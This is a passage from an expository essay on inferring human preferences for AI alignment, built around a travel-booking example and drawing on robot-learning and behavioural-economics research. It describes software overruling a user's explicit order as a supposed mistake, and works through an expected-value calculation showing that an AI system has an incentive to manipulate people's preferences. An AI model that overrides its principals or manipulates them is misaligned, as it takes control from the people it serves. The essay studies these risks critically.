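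The test can also miss a fixed bias completely. A clerk might overlook some good trips but never mistake a bad trip for a good one, so that v is 0. This clerk sees forced failures just as an unbiased clerk does, so no pattern of forced failures can distinguish this clerk from an unbiased one whose trips really go well less often.

Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could identify confirmation bias from choices alone, and which tests would identify a fixed bias when v is above 0. They also didn't test any human users.

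They acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and damage their trust, and write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited". They recommend testing only people who have agreed to it, when little is at stake, using contrary evidence they can verify. This excludes the procedure their theorem covers, which works by faking failures. A manager could show the clerk airline A's real record of delays instead, but the theorem doesn't establish how much that would reveal. A user who sticks with an option after several failures may also be right, since even a good airline sometimes has a run of delays.

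### Choosing what to ask

Questions are usually less disruptive than forced failures, but they still take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in 2026, treats a clarifying question as a move in an assistance game, so an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to improve what it does next. When the software had to guess which airline was worth 2 points more, it lost 1 point per trip on average, so a reliable answer would save that point on every future trip. If the software is 95% sure, the answer would save only 0.1 points per trip on average, which may not justify interrupting the manager.

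The software also has to find out what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu consider a robot that learns from demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee across a table. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. Their model gives each feature its own β:

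P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ is the path's total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. When βᵢ is close to 0, we can learn almost nothing about θᵢ from the demonstrations.

The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been paying attention to them. A language model removes those that few people would care about for the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes the person was concentrating on that feature.

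In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers measured the resulting change in the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best. Quality rose by 0.021 after an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explaining, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far.

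The explanation seems to have helped mainly by providing the learning algorithm with information about what people were attending to. When the algorithm did not use this information, quality fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When the algorithm used the same assumption about attention in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

People who struggled to demonstrate something may find it easier to choose between two examples. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same three researchers have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. Before the first question, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, usually a pair that differs on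 an unclear feature.

In simulations, this earned 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one task. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the results, and they worked best together. But the researchers told the robot which features were unclear, so the study didn't test whether it could find them itself.

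### Four tests for the clerk

Four tests can distinguish the four explanations for the clerk's bookings that have been open from the start:

- Move B to page one.
- Stop awarding miles on A, and make sure the clerk knows.
- Have the clerk book and pay for a personal trip on the same site, with B still on page two and no miles on offer.
- Ask the manager which airline to book.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies, assuming that the clerk has no personal preference between airlines and that, except in the first row, the manager prefers the lower fare.

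| Why the clerk books A | B on page one | No miles | Personal trip | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager prefers A | A | A | B | A |
| Habit | A | A | A | B |
| B is on page two | B | A | A | B |
| Air miles | A | B | B | B |

Moving B on the page shows whether the layout explains the clerk's choice of A, and removing the miles shows whether the miles explain it. If the clerk still books A after both changes, the personal trip can help show whether the clerk books it out of habit or because the manager likes it. A clerk who books A only to please the manager has no reason to pay extra for it on holiday.

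A few bookings may be enough. Suppose the clerk does what the table predicts on nine trips out of ten. After B moves to page one, one booking of B multiplies the odds of the page-layout explanation against each of the others by nine, and two bookings multiply them by 81.

The tests can fail if the clerk has more than one reason for booking A. Suppose the clerk rarely sees B and also wants the miles. If B moves to page one, the clerk may still book A for the miles. If the miles stop instead, the clerk may still book A because B is out of sight. Software that ran only these two tests would wrongly rule out both explanations, so it should also try making both changes at once.

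The personal trip is the weakest test. The clerk may like one of the airlines, and spending their own money may make them stop and think, which would break the habit. A clerk who knows about any of the tests may also book differently.

The first three tests concern the clerk, and only the manager's answer gives direct evidence of whether the manager shares the clerk's preferences. A manager can easily answer one question by saying "A", but few would answer dozens about how much extra to pay for a later departure or a shorter layover. The clerk's record may contain that information, and testing the clerk helps the software decide how far to rely on it.

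### Answers are behaviour too

The manager's answer is also a choice, so the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes applies to it. The manager might say "A" from habit, or to avoid a baggage charge that B has since dropped. It helps that the manager is answering for themselves and has no air miles at stake, but the observer still has to assume something about how people answer questions.

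The manager may also have no preference until someone asks. A manager who has never thought about airlines might choose A on the spot and then give similar answers later to be consistent. The software would then assign a higher probability to a preference that its question created. Asking again some weeks later, perhaps by offering A at $20 more than B, would better show how firm the preference is.

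Even when people have settled preferences, the wording of a question can affect what a system learns. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, telling people to focus on a single unclear feature quickly improved the robot's choices, but performance declined as the questions continued. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others, and its estimated weight grew relative to theirs. One participant in their study wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature.

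Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and decides whether to obey each one. They prove that if its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Any advantage comes from disobeying mistaken orders. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

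A robot with a wrong model may disobey orders that were right. Suppose the booking software's model includes only fares, and the manager asks for A because its seats are easier on a bad back. No preference for lower fares can explain the request, so the software treats it as a slip and books B. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys too often when its model lacks something the person cares about. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend making the model too complex rather than too simple.

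In theory, the best robot averages over all the reward functions it considers possible, but its decisions change if it has the wrong β. Using only the reward function that best fits the orders avoids this problem, because the robot then makes the same decisions even when β is wrong.

The best-fit robot should also obey almost every first order, because some reward function can nearly always explain a single request. Milli and colleagues therefore treat disobeying a first order as a warning sign. If the manager's first request is for A and the booking software is about to overrule it, the software's model probably lacks something the manager cares about, and it should book A.

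## Deciding which choices count as evidence of preference

If the manager asks for A and the software books B, the software has treated the request as a mistake. An observer can't tell mistakes from goals by behaviour alone, so somebody has to decide which choices count as evidence of preference. Economists have argued about this for decades, because governments face the same question when they design pensions or health insurance for people who choose inconsistently.

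### Choices made out of commitment

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices may not reveal preferences, even when nobody makes a mistake. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong. An observer that infers preferences from their choices will conclude that each cares more about the other's sentence than they do.

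In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop an act of torture because knowing about it makes you ill, you are acting from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than an available alternative.

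For example, the manager may enjoy flying but take the train to reduce emissions. Software that follows the manager's choices will book the train, while software that maximises the manager's comfort will book a flight. Taking the train isn't a mistake, so removing mistakes from the record doesn't settle which one the software should book. The reason for the choice also affects what it shows. If the manager takes the train only because company policy requires it, the choice is poor evidence of how they want to travel on holiday.

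### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without asking what lies behind a person's choices. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone deciding on the person's behalf should ignore. The order of the options is one example. Their rule is:

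x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the booking site sometimes shows baggage charges and sometimes doesn't, and the clerk chooses between three airlines as follows.

| Airlines on offer | Baggage charges shown? | The clerk books |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | A |
| A and B | Yes | B |
| A and C | No | A |
| A and C | Yes | A |
| B and C | No | B |
| B and C | Yes | B |

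The clerk never books C when A or B is available, so both rank above C. But the clerk sometimes books A over B and sometimes B over A, so neither ranks above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel decide what belongs in d by asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so colour is part of the option. The moment of choice belongs in d because it refers to the person choosing. Alice planned to eat at the cafe but gave in at the door of the donut shop, so she made two conflicting choices between the same two meals. The rule leaves the meals unranked, whereas the model of Evans and colleagues favoured her original plan.

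The rule never ranks an option below another from the set it was chosen from, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. The ranking also can't be circular, provided the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. In one of their examples, someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The rule therefore doesn't rank c above a, so the ranking isn't circular.

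But "never" is a strict condition, like Samuelson's, and the clerk's single booking of B in the original record is enough to leave A and B unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking approaches the standard one as departures from ordinary rational choice become small. However, their proof counts a departure as small when the chosen option is close to the best one. A clerk who rarely picks the wrong airline still departs completely from rational choice on those trips.

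Following the more frequent choice would avoid this problem, but they see two difficulties. The count depends on how finely we divide situations, and people may decide best in a rare situation. For example, the clerk may have booked B on the only day that a colleague explained the fares.

### Leaving out choices based on a misunderstanding

If every choice counts as evidence of preference, no choice can be a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel therefore exclude situations in which the person is wrong about the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if it was made in an excluded situation and conflicts with choices in the remaining ones.

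Evidence of misunderstanding can come from outside the choices. Suppose someone asks the clerk what B charges for a suitcase, and the clerk gives the old figure of $60. We can then exclude the first row of the table, where the clerk had to rely on memory. The clerk's remaining choices put B above A and A above C.

This standard is convincing when a simple question can expose the error, but its boundaries are less clear in other cases. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards, and that choices made when drug-related cues are present should not count. If the smell of a donut disrupts Alice's predictions in a milder way, perhaps her choice at the door shouldn't count either, and somebody has to decide how much disruption is enough to exclude a choice.

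The standard also does nothing about the clerk's air miles, because a clerk who books A for the miles understands the options perfectly.

### People who choose against the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the choices of people whom the default doesn't sway. Usually we see each person choose only once, under one default, so we can't tell directly who these people are. Goldin and Reck show how to work out their preferences as a group, given four assumptions:

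- The default doesn't change what people want.
- Which default a person faces is unrelated to how they would choose.
- If the default affects someone, it pulls them towards the default option.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under either default prefers that option.

Take a pension plan. When employees have to sign up, those who join are going against the default, so they would also have been in the plan under automatic enrolment. When enrolment is automatic, those who leave would also have stayed out under the other system. Adding the two groups gives everyone whose choice doesn't depend on the default. The share of them who want the pension is

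J / (J + L)

where J is the proportion who join when they have to sign up, and L is the proportion who leave when enrolment is automatic.

Goldin and Reck applied this method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. There, 49.1% of employees consistently chose to be in the plan (J) and 14.1% consistently chose to stay out (L). So 63.2% chose consistently, and 77.7% of those wanted to be in the plan.

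The remaining 36.8% followed whichever default they faced, so their choices don't reveal what they wanted. All of them might have wanted the pension, or none, so the share of all employees who wanted it could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Narrowing that range requires a theory of why people follow defaults. If employees who followed the default had the same preferences as consistent employees of similar age, sex, race and pay, the share is 75.0%. If people go against a default only when the benefit outweighs the effort, the share is 69.2%.

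The fourth assumption is the most important, and it fails when a bias affects choices under both defaults. An employee who always puts today's spending first may decline to join when enrolment isn't automatic and opt out when it is. The method counts this as a preference for not saving, even if the employee will regret it.

The method is also better suited to setting a policy than to advising one person. Of the employees who stayed in under automatic enrolment, about 57% would have signed up unprompted (49.1 out of 85.9), but the data don't show which ones. An assistant can still treat a choice as better evidence of preference when it goes against the easy option. If the clerk opens page two to book B, that is stronger evidence than booking A from page one.

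### Whether there is a rational self to recover

These methods try to recover preferences from behaviour distorted by misleading conditions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that much of this work assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that prevents it from acting on them. Psychologists can describe the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be complete. IRL makes a similar division when it splits a person into a reward function and a biased planner.

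In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and there may be no true value in between.

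They then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his real preference, we might ask what he would choose with unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. This improved Joe would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if nothing determines how to weigh health against pleasure, he could still have no preference, and he would break no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. He could also force himself to adopt a fixed preference, but it would be arbitrary, and there would be little reason to attribute it to the real Joe.

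Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical energy or for the same seat on the same flight. Choosing between comfort and a lower fare is more like choosing between cake and fruit, where neither option is plainly a mistake.

One defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, relies on structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This requirement doesn't presuppose an inner reasoner, so it answers the psychological objection. But coherence alone doesn't determine a unique answer, since a student could become consistent by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

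Another reply is that choices deserve respect because they are the person's own, whether or not they reflect hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel take this view, and Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that their framework withstands the criticism once we rethink its foundations. The framework can leave cake and fruit unranked, so using it doesn't require inventing a preference for Joe. The objection is a bigger problem for an observer that fits a single reward function, because a reward function ranks every pair of options whether or not the person does.

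Sugden (2021) stood by the charge in reply to his critics and argued that people's opportunities matter more fundamentally than their welfare. An assistant could apply this by showing the manager both flights and letting the manager choose. That avoids guessing but leaves the manager with the work the assistant was supposed to take over.

### Assumptions about goals and manipulation

One normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate is that the steps of a decision show its goal. They write the decision of Alice, the poker player, as two versions of a short computer program. In the first, she calls if her cards give her more than an even chance of winning. In the second, she calls if Bob's manner suggests that she has less than an even chance. Alice is therefore trying to win in the first version and to lose in the second. As before, this helps only an observer who knows what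 each quantity represents, and the quantities in a human brain are not labelled.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider choices that the system itself has influenced. A system might show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they love the products. Armstrong and Mindermann propose judging the new behaviour by the person's original reward function. If the system puts someone in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret under that function, it has overridden their preferences.

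Even a system that considers the new preferences very unlikely to be genuine may have a reason to create them. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10 points. The system could instead give the person a new goal that is easy to satisfy, worth 100 points if it counts as genuine and 9.95 by the original standard. If the system gives a 1% probability to the new goal being genuine, the expected value of manipulation is

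0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.95 = 10.85

The system therefore has an incentive to manipulate people. Excluding choices made under its own influence would remove this incentive, but informative adverts also influence what people buy, so designers would need to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Another problem with the definition is that if a person is less than perfectly rational, the system can reduce their regret by taking control of their decisions.

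### What a person would endorse on reflection

An appealing alternative is to let people judge their own choices after careful thought. Infante and colleagues recount how the statistician Leonard Savage did this with a puzzle about gambles. People choose between gambles 1 and 2 in the first situation, and between gambles 3 and 4 in the second. The table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 lottery tickets someone draws.

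| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Savage did too when he first saw the problem described in terms of probabilities. Listing the prizes by ticket shows that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference within either pair, and that the two choices are identical for tickets 1 to 11. He should have picked either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 according to his own theory.

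Reflection helped Savage see the conflict, but his theory didn't determine which choice to change. Other people may not accept that there is a conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to this puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. What a person endorses on reflection may therefore depend on which arguments they hear, and in what order.

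Bernheim and Rangel raise a related problem with asking people to choose between their own conflicting choices. If we ask Alice in the morning whether to trust her plan or her desire at the door, she is not tempted, just as she was not when she made the plan. If we ask her at the door, she answers while tempted. Treating either answer as final assumes we already know which point of view has more authority, which is what we wanted to find out.

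Reflection may still be the best available test for an important decision that the person has time to consider. If the manager sees the full list of bookings, learns about the air miles and still wants A, the software has good reason to book it. The software can't run this test on every flight, so it would have to predict what the manager would endorse, which requires a model of how the manager reflects.

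### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often have no common scale for comparing those values, and want different things in different contexts. It concludes that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such comparisons. Other systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should do what a good assistant would do.

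This standard deals with the air miles better than the others do. A clerk who books A for the miles may be consistent, well informed and happy with the choice on reflection. But a norm that booking agents must not favour an airline for private gain rules out copying that choice, and the software doesn't have to work out what the miles are worth to the clerk. Another norm could require comparing fares before every booking, which would prevent the software from inheriting the clerk's habit.

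However, the software would need a source for these norms. If it learned them by watching booking agents, and most agents collected miles, it might conclude that collecting miles is acceptable. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish the norm from common breaches of it, much as an observer has to distinguish goals from mistakes.

Negotiation has the same problem, because what people say in a negotiation is also behaviour. An airline that wants to protect its loyalty scheme has a reason to exaggerate how much the scheme benefits travellers, just as the two managers had a reason to exaggerate their taste for morning flights. Someone must also decide who takes part. The manager, the employer and the clerk have obvious claims, but people who live under the flight path might want a say too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that people often contest such standards, and favours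 procedures based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences.

Norms have the practical advantage that people can read them. An employee can object to a written rule about air miles more easily than to a weight inside a learned reward function. But a rule specific enough to check won't cover every booking, and with a general rule, such as "act in the traveller's interest", the software still has to infer that interest from the manager's choices.
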